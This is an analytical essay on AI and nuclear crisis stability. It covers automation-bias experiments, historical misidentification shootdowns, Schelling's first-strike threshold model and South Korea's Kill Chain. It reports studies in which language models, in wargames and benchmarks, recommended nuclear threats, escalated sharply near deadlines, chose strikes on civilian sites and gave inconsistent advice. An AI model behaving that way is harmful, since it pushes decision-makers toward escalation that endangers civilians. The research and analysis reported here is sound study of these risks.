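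Neither experiment isolates the effect of time. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched about 3.4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both a shorter limit and a better-hidden aircraft, and they always came last. The shorter limit, the harder pictures or tiredness could explain the rise. A clean test would show everyone the same pictures and randomly set the limit at seven seconds, thirty seconds or two minutes. Horowitz and Kahn did not attempt this because they think earlier research had already established that time pressure makes people rely on machines.

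More time would also help only if people had something to check. In the hardest pictures, one of the three identifying features was completely invisible, so participants could not have told whether the AI was right no matter how long they looked. A missile crew with a single fused display is in much the same position.

Real systems may produce more automation bias than these experiments did. The AI in the test was wrong about half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite earlier findings that people miss more of a machine's errors when it is consistently accurate. The crew of an air defence system that had been right 99 times in a row would have had little practice in doubting it.

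### An airliner, a bomber and a school

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards the ship. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down. It was Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and all 290 people on board died.

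Kahn and colleagues present the USS Vincennes' 1988 downing of an Iranian airliner as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected the result. The US Navy's investigation suggests instead that the crew misread or misremembered correct data during a gunfight. The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while men in the control room reported one that was descending and sending a military code. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning that the aircraft might be a threat.

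Patriot batteries made the opposite mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Early in the invasion, an American battery's software classified a returning British Tornado bomber as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the software defined anti-radiation missiles too broadly and that the Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. It also found that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that its system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two accidents to a chain of human and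 machine failures, including a habit of defaulting to automated settings.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado because new evidence was already on its way. The right evidence was on the Vincennes's consoles all along, so another minute would have helped only if someone had used it to reread the altitude. Training shaped how the Patriot crew used its minute, which gives some support to the view that West Point's teaching could matter.

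On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. The dispute over the strike is about how much weight people gave to AI. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

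Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a person makes the final decision on a strike. Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played at Minab.

Officials could be right that people relied on the software too much even if Palantir is right that it did not malfunction. If a database still listed the building as a military site, the software could have worked as designed and passed the error on. The fact that a person approved the strike does not show how much people relied on the software, because approval can mean anything from a fresh look at recent pictures to a click. Minab is also a doubtful example of a decision that someone had to make in minutes, because planners had listed the first day's targets long before the war and had time to check for a school.

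### Language models as advisers

Language models are attractive when deadlines are short because they can draft options in seconds. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but models could still shape the options those people see. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) therefore asked eight models from American and Chinese developers what a state should do in 151 situations written by experts. They asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

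In the 76 situations about an escalating crisis, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats were much more common. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

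The answers also varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an officer who asks once has an 80 per cent chance of not seeing it.

An officer could ask a model the same question five times in a minute and compare the answers. Disagreement would be a useful warning, but agreement would be less informative because all five answers come from one model, just as the five launch reports in 1983 came from one source. Google's Gemini gave the most consistent answers in the benchmark and also recommended nuclear use most often.

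The models' advice depended more on which country they were advising than on the wording. They recommended a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Jensen and colleagues caution that this may be partly appropriate, since states have different nuclear doctrines, and the models did cite them. In one sample of answers advising China, a quarter mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Still, an allied planner who used such a model to play North Korea in a rehearsal would face an unusually threatening opponent and could not tell how much of the threat was based on evidence.

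Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes the closest thing to such a comparison for the Taiwan Strait, a game that George Mason University ran in December 2023. The game is now dated because it used GPT-4, which newer systems have long surpassed. A team of people and the model each played senior American officials in the same fictional 2026 crisis. A US destroyer had broken down in the Taiwan Strait, and Chinese forces were blocking the ships that came to help.

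The human team threatened force, launched cyber operations and escorted merchant ships through the strait. GPT-4 mostly recommended defensive steps and high-level talks. The players representing China backed down against the human team, but against GPT-4 they attacked Kinmen and Matsu, islands that Taiwan holds close to the Chinese coast, to prepare for an invasion. Caution did worse here, but this was only one game. The China players were also Americans on the institute's staff who were not fully separated from the human team's discussions.

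GPT-4 was more useful as a source of ideas. It proposed evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the people had considered. They said afterwards that they would probably have adopted many of these ideas if a staff member had suggested them. But the model did not answer some direct questions, and the organisers did not ask again.

GPT-4's caution was not typical of language models. Jensen and colleagues cite a US–China wargame without nuclear weapons in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. A model's restraint in one game is weak evidence of how it or its successor would behave in another.

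### What deadlines did to GPT-5.2

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's move. The action could differ from the stated intention, and the choices ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline written into the scenario.

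GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models and won six of its eight games with a deadline. If deadlines had made no difference, all six wins would have fallen in those eight games only about 3 per cent of the time. The model was also far more aggressive with a deadline. On Payne's scale, 175 is nuclear posturing, 850 is a threat of strategic nuclear attack and 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median highest level was 175 in the open-ended games and 900 in those with a deadline.

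Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war in Payne's games. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulator occasionally replaced a nuclear move with a more extreme one to imitate accidents and unauthorised actions. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Some of Payne's footnotes list the all-out attacks as the model's choices, but the main text explains that they were simulated accidents.

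The rival models failed to predict the change. Claude, well ahead on the eleventh of 12 turns, interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakening resolve, then lost to a threat of strategic nuclear attack. A staff that used AI to forecast an opponent's moves from past behaviour could make the same mistake, because behaviour in a long crisis may be a poor guide to what the opponent will do when time runs out.

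Payne's deadlines limited the number of turns but did not shorten the time a model had for each decision. As the last turn approached, restraint meant certain defeat for a player that was behind, so the deadline changed the consequences of each choice. Payne also built the deadlines into particular stories, including a fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival, so the story may account for some of the difference.

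The benchmark by Jensen and colleagues also included GPT-5.2, so it gives a rough check on Payne's games. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option increased the model's nuclear recommendations by 4.2 percentage points. The effect is in the same direction as in Payne's games but far smaller. A few alarming sentences apparently affect the model much less than a long contest it is about to lose.

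### How far a prompt can restrain a model

Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that ordinary users can control much of this behaviour. They had Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. They repeated the simulation ten times for each setting and scored how far the countries escalated. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, cut the average score by 48 per cent. Telling the model to write down ways of de-escalating before acting cut it by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear actions. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 per cent.

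Elbaum and Panter conclude from this that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But they tested only one model, starting from a peaceful situation, and did not score whether the countries achieved their aims. A country that never responds would get an excellent score, and the George Mason game suggests what an opponent might do to it. If fewer than 50 added words can more than halve escalation, other words could presumably increase it, and the person writing the prompt in a crisis would be in a hurry.

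Even the language of the prompt can affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports on a nuclear game in which nine models faced the same position after the same history, with only the language changed. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The United States, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan work in four languages, so allies could ask the same model the same question and get different advice.

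A model that shows restraint about nuclear weapons may still choose to strike civilian sites. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, and all three models sometimes did so. Llama chose such strikes about 3.5 times per simulation and Gemini 0.9 times. The models also accepted more civilian harm as the simulations went on, with the average score rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. An army that swapped one model for another would therefore change the risk it took with civilians, even if its rules stayed the same.

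### From a game to a command post

Simulations are good for finding weaknesses. If a model changes its advice when someone repeats or translates the question, a staff has reason to test its own software for the same fault before a crisis. Unlike exercises with generals, simulations are also cheap enough to repeat hundreds of times.

We cannot tell from these tests how often a real staff would escalate. In Payne's games, each model played a whole government, with no allies to consult and no adviser to object. Jensen and colleagues offered a fixed list of answers that left out asking for more information, usually the most valuable step when an alarm has a 9 per cent chance of being real. When they reran a sample of crisis questions with "none of the above" added, the models picked it in 19 per cent of answers. The alternatives the models proposed mostly combined or qualified the listed options,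 for example diplomacy backed by pressure. Armed forces would also add their own instructions, documents and tools, and newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the exact percentages will not carry over.

Neither the experiments on people nor those on models measured how often a bad recommendation becomes an order. The cadet experiments measured how often trained people follow wrong advice about the shape of an aircraft's tail, which a guide can settle. The simulations measured what models recommend when nobody is there to refuse. Multiplying the two rates would not give the chance that a bad recommendation becomes an order, because no guide shows whether a launcher's crew means to fire. To estimate that chance, researchers would have to give working staffs a real decision-support system, include some wrong recommendations, and randomly give the staffs two or twenty minutes to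 decide.

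## When does a shorter decision time make it attractive to strike first?

A leader with only two minutes to decide can still choose to wait. The lack of time becomes dangerous when waiting seems likely to leave the leader's side worse off than attacking. That depends on how much of each side's force would survive a first strike and how strongly each side suspects the other of planning one.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

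In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a paper for the American think tank RAND, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational opponents could reason themselves into a war that neither wanted. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980). The chapter opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same fear. If surprise gives an advantage, fear of being attacked is a reason to attack first.

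Schelling, an economist, first tested the idea on two perfectly informed players. He gave peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack by both sides 0, and falling victim to a surprise attack −0.5. Each player also had a chance, known to both, of attacking senselessly, through madness or by accident. No spiral of fear appeared. If either player's chance of a senseless attack was above 50 per cent, both attacked. If both chances were lower, neither chose to attack, because each knew that the other had too little reason to strike.

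The spiral appears when fear makes the players gradually more likely to attack. For example, a frightened householder's hand shakes, the burglar notices, and each becomes a little more likely to fire. Schelling saw the same effect in governments' warning systems. Operators can mistake an attacking aircraft for a seagull or the reverse, and on a fixed budget, reducing one error increases the other. A more frightened government will tell its operators to accept weaker evidence of an attack. This makes it more likely to launch on a false alarm, so its opponent usually has reason to accept weaker evidence too.

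Suppose each side has a 5 per cent chance of attacking in a crisis for reasons of its own, and adds half a percentage point for every percentage point of risk it sees that the other will attack. Both settle at 10 per cent, because 5 plus half of 10 is 10. If each adds nine tenths of a point instead, both settle at 50 per cent. If each adds a full point, the risk keeps growing until one side attacks. Commanders with less time to check an alarm have to act on weaker evidence, which pushes both sides towards the higher figures.

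Both governments would be safer if they agreed to demand more evidence, but neither could check that the other kept the agreement, because inspectors cannot see how long operators will wait or how sure they must be. Confidence thresholds in AI warning software present the same problem, since an officer can lower one from 90 to 70 per cent without any change visible to a satellite. Schelling also warned that some improvements to a warning system can backfire by leading both sides to accept more false alarms.

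### The threshold for striking first

Three values are enough to calculate how much fear would justify an attack. Let P be the value of peace, W the value of a war after striking first, L the value of a war after being struck first, and q the chance that the enemy is about to attack. A side that strikes gets W, whatever the enemy intended. A side that waits gets P if no attack comes and L if one does. Striking is therefore better when

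W > (1 − q) × P + q × L

which rearranges to

q > (P − W) / (P − L)

With P = 0, W = −60 and L = −100, a side should strike only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 60 per cent. Striking when no attack was coming loses 60 points, because it turns peace into war. Waiting when one was coming loses 40, because the war is then worth −100 instead of −60. Schelling gives the same rule in a footnote, with slightly different payoffs.

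| Case | W | L | Strike if the chance of attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | −60 | −100 | 60% |
| AI targeting makes a first strike more effective | −30 | −100 | 30% |
| The side's own forces can survive a first blow | −60 | −65 | 92% |

Software that finds more of the enemy's launchers halves the threshold, which is how likely an enemy attack must be before striking first is attractive. Forces that can survive an attack raise the threshold to about 92 per cent, because a side that waits by mistake then loses only five points.

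The threshold also depends on the value of peace, P. If a government expects to lose the dispute without a fight, P might be −20 instead of 0, and the threshold falls from 60 to 50 per cent. These numbers are invented, and no leader could put exact figures on a war, so the formula is useful mainly for working out whether a new weapon or a shorter warning makes striking first more or less attractive.

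### Better targeting and shorter time

Faster targeting and shorter warning affect different parts of the calculation, though analysts often treat them as one danger. Faster targeting changes W, which lowers the threshold for striking first. Shorter warning doesn't change W or L, but it stops leaders from checking whether q is as high as it seems.

Better targeting can make a strike attractive even when there is plenty of time. Suppose that after weeks of satellite pictures and diplomacy, a government thinks an attack is as likely as not. If it would strike first only when the probability of attack is above 60 per cent, it waits. If better targeting lowers that threshold to 30 per cent, it strikes. Another week would then change the decision only if it produced evidence that brought the estimate below 30 per cent.

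Here W means a war in which a side fires before the enemy's missiles land. In the previous section's example, one satellite alarm in a severe crisis raised the chance of attack to 91 per cent, and a radar that then detected nothing lowered it to 9 per cent. With the starting values, a leader who has to decide before the radar reports will fire, and about one time in eleven there will have been no attack. With one more minute, the same leader would hold fire whenever the radar detected nothing. The lack of time therefore causes the mistaken war, even though the weapons are no better than before.

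If the leader's forces could survive the blow, the threshold would be 92 per cent and the leader would wait even without the radar report. The one-point margin results only from the numbers chosen here; if L were −61, the threshold would be 98 per cent. The closer L comes to W, the less it matters whether a missile takes four minutes or forty, since the leader can retaliate afterwards. Short decision time therefore creates little incentive to strike first unless a side also expects to lose a great deal by being struck.

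One side's software can lower both sides' thresholds. If country A's targeting improves, its W rises from −60 to −30. Country B now expects to lose more if A strikes first, so B's L might fall from −100 to −130. B's threshold drops to 46 per cent, although B has bought nothing new. Each government also knows that the other has more reason to attack, so both raise their estimates of q.

Schelling showed that a government can even gain by being unable to surprise its enemy. In one version of his game, one player has a 60 per cent chance of attacking senselessly and the other a 20 per cent chance. The saner player attacks in self-defence, the opponent expects this and attacks too, and both end with nothing. If the saner player could not achieve surprise, it would do better not to attack. Both would hold back, and the saner player would expect a small gain instead of zero.

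How much AI improves a first strike is uncertain. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, accepts that drones and algorithms could track mobile launchers almost in real time, which is the danger that Shanahan warned of. But locating a launcher does not guarantee hitting it, because at 40 kilometres an hour it travels almost seven kilometres during a ten-minute missile flight. To disarm an opponent, an attacker must also hit every launcher at about the same time, while the opponent is trying to hide them.

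Suppose the attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 launchers. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent, and on average two survive. Two surviving launchers may mean catastrophe for the attacker if they carry nuclear missiles, but destroying 18 of 20 is a great success if all of them carry conventional warheads. AI targeting is therefore likely to tempt commanders most in the conventional part of a war, unless they cannot tell which launchers are nuclear.

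Leaders also act on their own estimate of W, which may be wrong. Horowitz argues that users often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, until their expectations match its performance. Suppose a general believes that new targeting software has raised W to −30 when it is still −60. At a 40 per cent chance of attack, the general would recommend striking, even though striking is worth −60 and waiting averages −40. The temptation to strike can therefore be greatest while the software is new and its faults are still unknown. Horowitz notes that nobody yet has the evidence to measure such effects in nuclear forces.

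### Use it or lose it

Leaders face "use it or lose it" pressure when they expect an attack to destroy their weapons, or the means of ordering their use, before they can act. In the model their L is very low, so even a modest fear of attack can justify firing.

Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026), a blog post of long excerpts from Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence*, gives his account of how this pressure builds. A country can protect its ability to retaliate by detecting an attack early enough to launch its weapons before they are hit, or by hiding, moving or burying them so that they are hard to destroy. Money spent on one is not available for the other. Whenever an alarm is unclear, a country that relies on early warning faces an awful choice between launching and risking the loss of its weapons, while one whose weapons would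 survive can wait. Its enemy, knowing this, can be calmer too. Schelling's rule is "When in doubt, wait" if both countries have weapons that would survive.

Getting some weapons ready creates pressure to strike first. Bombers that take off in a crisis burn fuel and tire their crews. If commanders call them back, they return less prepared than before they left and sit exposed on their bases. A liquid-fuelled missile poses a similar problem if it cannot stay fuelled for long, because the commander must soon either fire it or stand it down. Schelling saw the same problem in the mobilizations of 1914, when moving armies to the border by rail for defence was also the first step of an attack, and stopping halfway was dangerous.

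Solid fuel therefore has two opposite effects on crisis stability. It removes the warning that fuelling used to give the other side, but it also means the missile's owner no longer has to choose quickly between firing a fuelled missile and standing it down. A launcher that can sit ready for months puts less pressure on its commander, as long as the enemy cannot find it.

Surviving launchers are of little use if the leaders are dead or cut off, so some governments delegate launch authority. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) notes that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did so in various circumstances. North Korea's nuclear law also provides for retaliation if an attack endangers the country's command system.

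Delegating authority to fire makes a strike on the leaders less useful to the enemy and gives the leaders less reason to fire early. If delegation raised L from −100 to −70, the leaders' threshold for striking first would rise from 60 to 86 per cent. But more people could then start a war by mistake. If 20 commanders each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing wrongly during a crisis, the chance that at least one did so would be about 2 per cent. The enemy would have to add that risk to its own estimate of q.

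Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, describes this trade-off in terms of positive and negative control. Positive control means that forces fire when the proper authority orders it, and negative control means that they do not fire otherwise. Delegation protects positive control against an attack on the leadership but weakens negative control.

The Soviet Union tried a compromise, a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz write that once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working link to the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. The leaders could therefore hold fire during an unclear alarm, knowing that retaliation did not depend on their survival. According to Horowitz, accounts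 differ on how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

A system like Dead Hand makes it dangerous to attack an enemy's communications, even in a conventional war. Players in the CSIS crisis games favoured attacks on their rival's network, and CSIS warned that an army making them must avoid blinding its rival enough to trigger such a system. Horowitz expects automation to tempt states that doubt their forces would survive, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, the most. Their command networks are also the easiest for an enemy to cut by accident.

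### The record of pre-emptive wars

The most awkward fact for this theory is that preemptive wars are very rare. In the 1995 article *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth: Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen*, the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three among the wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

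According to Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a teaching page, a pre-emptive war breaks out when the advantage of striking first outweighs the costs of war, which rarely happens. Suppose two equally strong states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each 20. Each expects 50 − 20 = 30 from fighting, so both would accept any division that gives each at least 30. If striking first adds 10 to the attacker's expected share, each expects 40 from attacking, and the range of shares that both would accept narrows from 30–70 to 40–60. If it adds more than 20, each expects more than 50 from attacking, so no division satisfies both.

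In this example, a first-strike advantage of 10 leaves less room for a settlement, so a misjudgement of the other side's strength is more likely to end in fighting, although the advantage does not cause a war by itself. AI that helps a first strike could therefore make war more likely without adding to Reiter's list.

Political consequences also deter leaders from striking first. In October 1973 Israel's government learned hours in advance that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, but chose not to strike first, largely to keep American support. If losing an ally's support lowers W by another 20 points in the model, the threshold rises from 60 to 80 per cent.

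*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, an academic study, classes between 19 and 33 per cent of the 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars as pre-emptive or preventive, with a best estimate of 29 per cent. The share was 15 to 18 per cent between 1815 and 1900 and 30 to 39 per cent after 1945. These figures seem to contradict Reiter's, but they include preventive wars, which, unlike pre-emptive ones, aim to stop an enemy from growing stronger over months or years. If Reiter's count is right, most of the wars in this group were preventive, and minutes of warning had little to do with them.

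Reiter's count is good evidence that mutual fear seldom starts a war on its own, but it is weaker evidence about decisions made in minutes, because the leaders in all three cases had days or weeks to think. They attacked because they feared waiting would be worse, and more time did not remove that fear. The count also leaves out crises in which a leader nearly struck first, and it contains no war between two nuclear powers that began with a false alarm. The absence of such a war over a few decades is reassuring, but it cannot rule out a small yearly risk, and even a small risk matters when the war would be so destructive.

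### Does AI favour the attacker?

The fear that AI will encourage first strikes assumes that it helps attackers more than defenders. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) summarises the argument behind this fear, made influential by Robert Jervis, that states compete harder for security and wars become more likely when technology, geography or politics makes attacking easier and more effective. Schelling made a similar argument about 1914. If a hundred miles of rough sea had separated the European powers, he wrote, the technology of the time would have favoured the country under attack, and mobilising first would have mattered much less.

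AI could help an attacker find launchers, but it could also help the defender hide them. Suppose a country has 20 launchers and 60 identical-looking decoys, and the attacker has 40 missiles that never miss. The attacker will destroy ten launchers on average. Software that could tell the launchers from the decoys would let the same 40 missiles destroy all 20. But the defender can use its own software to plan routes, design better decoys and predict when satellites will pass overhead. Which side gains more depends on how quickly each adapts, and no public evidence shows which side that will be.

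At sea, the defender seems to have the advantage for now. Horowitz thinks missile submarines will remain hard to track because underwater drones have little power, radio barely works underwater, and watching even the narrow passages would take a great many sensors. He thinks the main thing that could change this is faster progress in AI and related technologies, such as batteries and communications.

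Missile defence can also make striking first more attractive. Suppose country B has 100 missiles and A can intercept 20 of them. If B strikes first, 80 get through. If A strikes first and destroys 75 of B's missiles, B can fire only 25 in return, and five get through. A's interceptors stop a larger share of the weakened attack, which gives A more reason to go first. Schelling raised this possibility in *Arms and Influence* and added that the effect depends on whether the interceptors protect missiles or cities. Interceptors around B's launchers would make A's first strike less effective and raise A's threshold for striking first.

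### Fear as a restraint

Leaders who know that a small clash could get out of control may avoid the clash. Schelling compared this to quarrelsome passengers in a canoe, who can be safer than they would be in a rowing boat because the canoe's instability makes them careful. In the model, a government that expects a first strike to end in nuclear war might set W at −90 and L at −100, which puts its threshold at 90 per cent.

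This restraint works on deliberate decisions but does much less to prevent a war that begins with a false alarm or an unauthorised launch, and the fear of losing control can make such a launch seem more likely. Leaders may also underestimate the danger. Johnson argues that they tend to overestimate their own control over events and to see the enemy as more centralised and disciplined than it is. A leader who does both would probably mistake an enemy officer's error for the first move of a planned attack.

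A government could try to use the fear of losing control to pressure an opponent. Nuclear threats against another nuclear power are hard to believe, because carrying them out would invite retaliation. Schelling proposed a threat that leaves something to chance, in which a government raises the risk of a disaster that neither side wants and waits for the other to give way. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a computer programmed to launch would make the threat more believable, because it would launch regardless of the consequences. This is like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other.

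Three surveys in Britain tested the idea. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin first warned NATO vaguely not to use missiles or strike aircraft, then threatened to use nuclear weapons if it did. In some versions, he had also announced that AI would launch the weapons automatically as soon as Russian sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. Members of parliament read the nuclear threat both with and without this announcement, while members of the public read only one version.

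| Participants | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it make them less willing to cross Russia's line? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Yes | Not significantly |
| 117 members of parliament, 2024 | No | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |

The 2023 version stated that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that line from later surveys to make the test harder. Puzzlingly, the politicians were more willing to back down even though they did not think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought giving way to a machine was easier to justify.

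Participants in each survey read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat. A real government would have to prove that its system existed without revealing how it worked, and would have a reason to bluff. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) acknowledges this problem and calls the effects "meaningful but modest". The surveys also measured opinions about an imaginary crisis, and the sample of 117 politicians was small.

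One result suggests that an automated threat could encourage a first strike. In the 2023 survey, automation added more than 13 percentage points to the public's estimate of the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line. A government that believed the same would have a higher q even if it backed down, and a rise from 50 to 63 per cent would take q past the 60 per cent threshold. However, the surveys included no question about striking first, and the politicians saw no significant increase in the risk of an accident.

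Johnson considered the same idea two years before the surveys appeared and rejected it. Johnson accepts that an automatic response could make a threat more credible because it would not depend on a person's nerve. But nobody could stop the machine once it was on, and an enemy or a third party could interfere with it by corrupting its data to prevent a response or faking an attack to trigger one. Johnson concludes that the risks outweigh any likely gain in bargaining, but acknowledges that the argument is mostly deductive.

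A rough calculation supports Johnson's conclusion. Suppose a government values the disputed territory at 10 and a nuclear war at −1,000, and suppose, generously, that the politicians' nine points mean a nine-point rise in the chance that the opponent gives way. The threat then gains the government 0.9 on average, and an extra accident risk of 0.09 per cent, about 1 in 1,100, would cancel that gain. Schwartz and Horowitz also advise against building such systems, but they worry that a government losing a war might care more about the nine points than about the accident. Nobody knows whether a real system could keep its error rate below 1 in 1,100. Horowitz points out that software that detects nuclear attacks would have to learn from simulations, because there have been hardly any real attacks.

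## How does this work out on the Korean Peninsula?

South Korea plans to destroy North Korean missiles before they launch, and to strike the North's leaders if the North attacks. North Korean law calls for an immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the leader's control of the weapons. Each plan is partly a response to the other, so software that lets one side act faster changes the threat the other side faces.

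### The Kill Chain and its 30 minutes

Alongside American nuclear weapons, South Korea relies on a three-part conventional defence that officials call the three-axis system. The Kill Chain would strike launchers and weapons sites if a North Korean attack looked imminent. Korea Air and Missile Defense would shoot down missiles that the Kill Chain missed. Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation would answer an attack by striking Kim Jong Un's possible hideouts and the headquarters he commands from. The Council on Foreign Relations' *South Korea's Revitalized "Three-Axis" System* traces the present design to the North's fifth nuclear test, in 2016, although Seoul had announced the Kill Chain in 2013.

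Work (2023), in *Navigating South Korea's Plan for Preemption*, notes that the army's Hyunmoo missiles would serve both the Kill Chain and the retaliation plan, and that all three parts could operate at once. In the few minutes before a Hyunmoo hit, North Korean officers would have little chance of telling whether it was aimed at a launcher or at Kim's bunker.

The defence ministry wants the Kill Chain to detect, identify, decide and strike within 30 minutes. That was enough against liquid-fuelled missiles, which took up to 40 minutes to prepare, but not against a solid-fuel launcher that may need only five minutes. The 30 minutes include the South Korean missile's flight. The table's estimate of the flight time is √(2R/g) plus a minute for the engine burn.

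| Distance to the launcher (km) | Flight of the South Korean missile (minutes) | Left for everything else if the launcher needs 40 minutes | Left if it needs five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 36.6 | 1.6 |
| 200 | 4.4 | 35.6 | 0.6 |
| 300 | 5.1 | 34.9 | −0.1 |

At 200 kilometres, South Korea would have about 36 seconds to detect the launcher, identify it, get a decision and fire. Even with perfect software, the president would have at most about 36 seconds to decide. An armed drone already circling over the launcher could strike much sooner, but that would mean flying it over North Korea before a war had begun.

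South Korea can gain time by counting from the moment the launcher leaves its tunnel or shed. A 20-kilometre drive at 40 kilometres an hour takes half an hour, so the 30-minute goal can be met again. But leaving the shed is much weaker evidence of an attack, because crews also leave for tests. North Korea fired 12 missiles on 14 March 2026 and about ten on 20 August, according to the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank in Washington. The Straits Times' *Kim Jong Un urges drone dominance as North Korea fires missiles, rockets* reported around ten more projectiles on 29 October. All three salvos were tests, but the crews must have driven out and prepared to fire much as they would before an attack. A government that struck whenever it saw crews preparing a salvo would have attacked North Korea over a test three times in eight months.

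The Council on Foreign Relations reports that military experts generally consider the Kill Chain lawful only if South Korea has clear evidence that a North Korean attack is imminent and strikes in proportion to the threat. The evidence is clearest when the North Korean crew raises its missile to fire, but by then the South Korean weapon should already be in the air.

Sensors are another limit. American guidelines kept South Korea from building rockets for its own spy satellites until 2021, and it then planned to have five in orbit by 2025. If one of the five passed over a given site every two hours, a satellite would be overhead at some point during a launcher's 35-minute trip from shed to launch about three times in ten. Software cannot find a launcher that no sensor has photographed, so Seoul still needs American aircraft and satellites to fill the gaps.

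### What Seoul is adding

Choi's March 2026 study of South Korea's military AI lists what the armed forces want from AI in each part of the system. The right-hand column below adds the work the software would not do.

| Part | Planned AI | What it would not speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Kill Chain | Identifying and tracking targets, handling several at once, drones and robots | Judging whether a crew means to fire |
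| Missile defence | Predicting trajectories, assigning interceptors, fusing sensor data, filtering false alarms | Waiting for a manoeuvring missile to commit itself |
| Massive retaliation | Decision support, managing target lists, assessing damage | Little, because retaliation has no fixed deadline |

The Kill Chain's stated goals are to decide on strikes faster and to make fewer errors. These goals conflict if officers save time by checking less, but software can serve both by removing false targets before an officer sees them.

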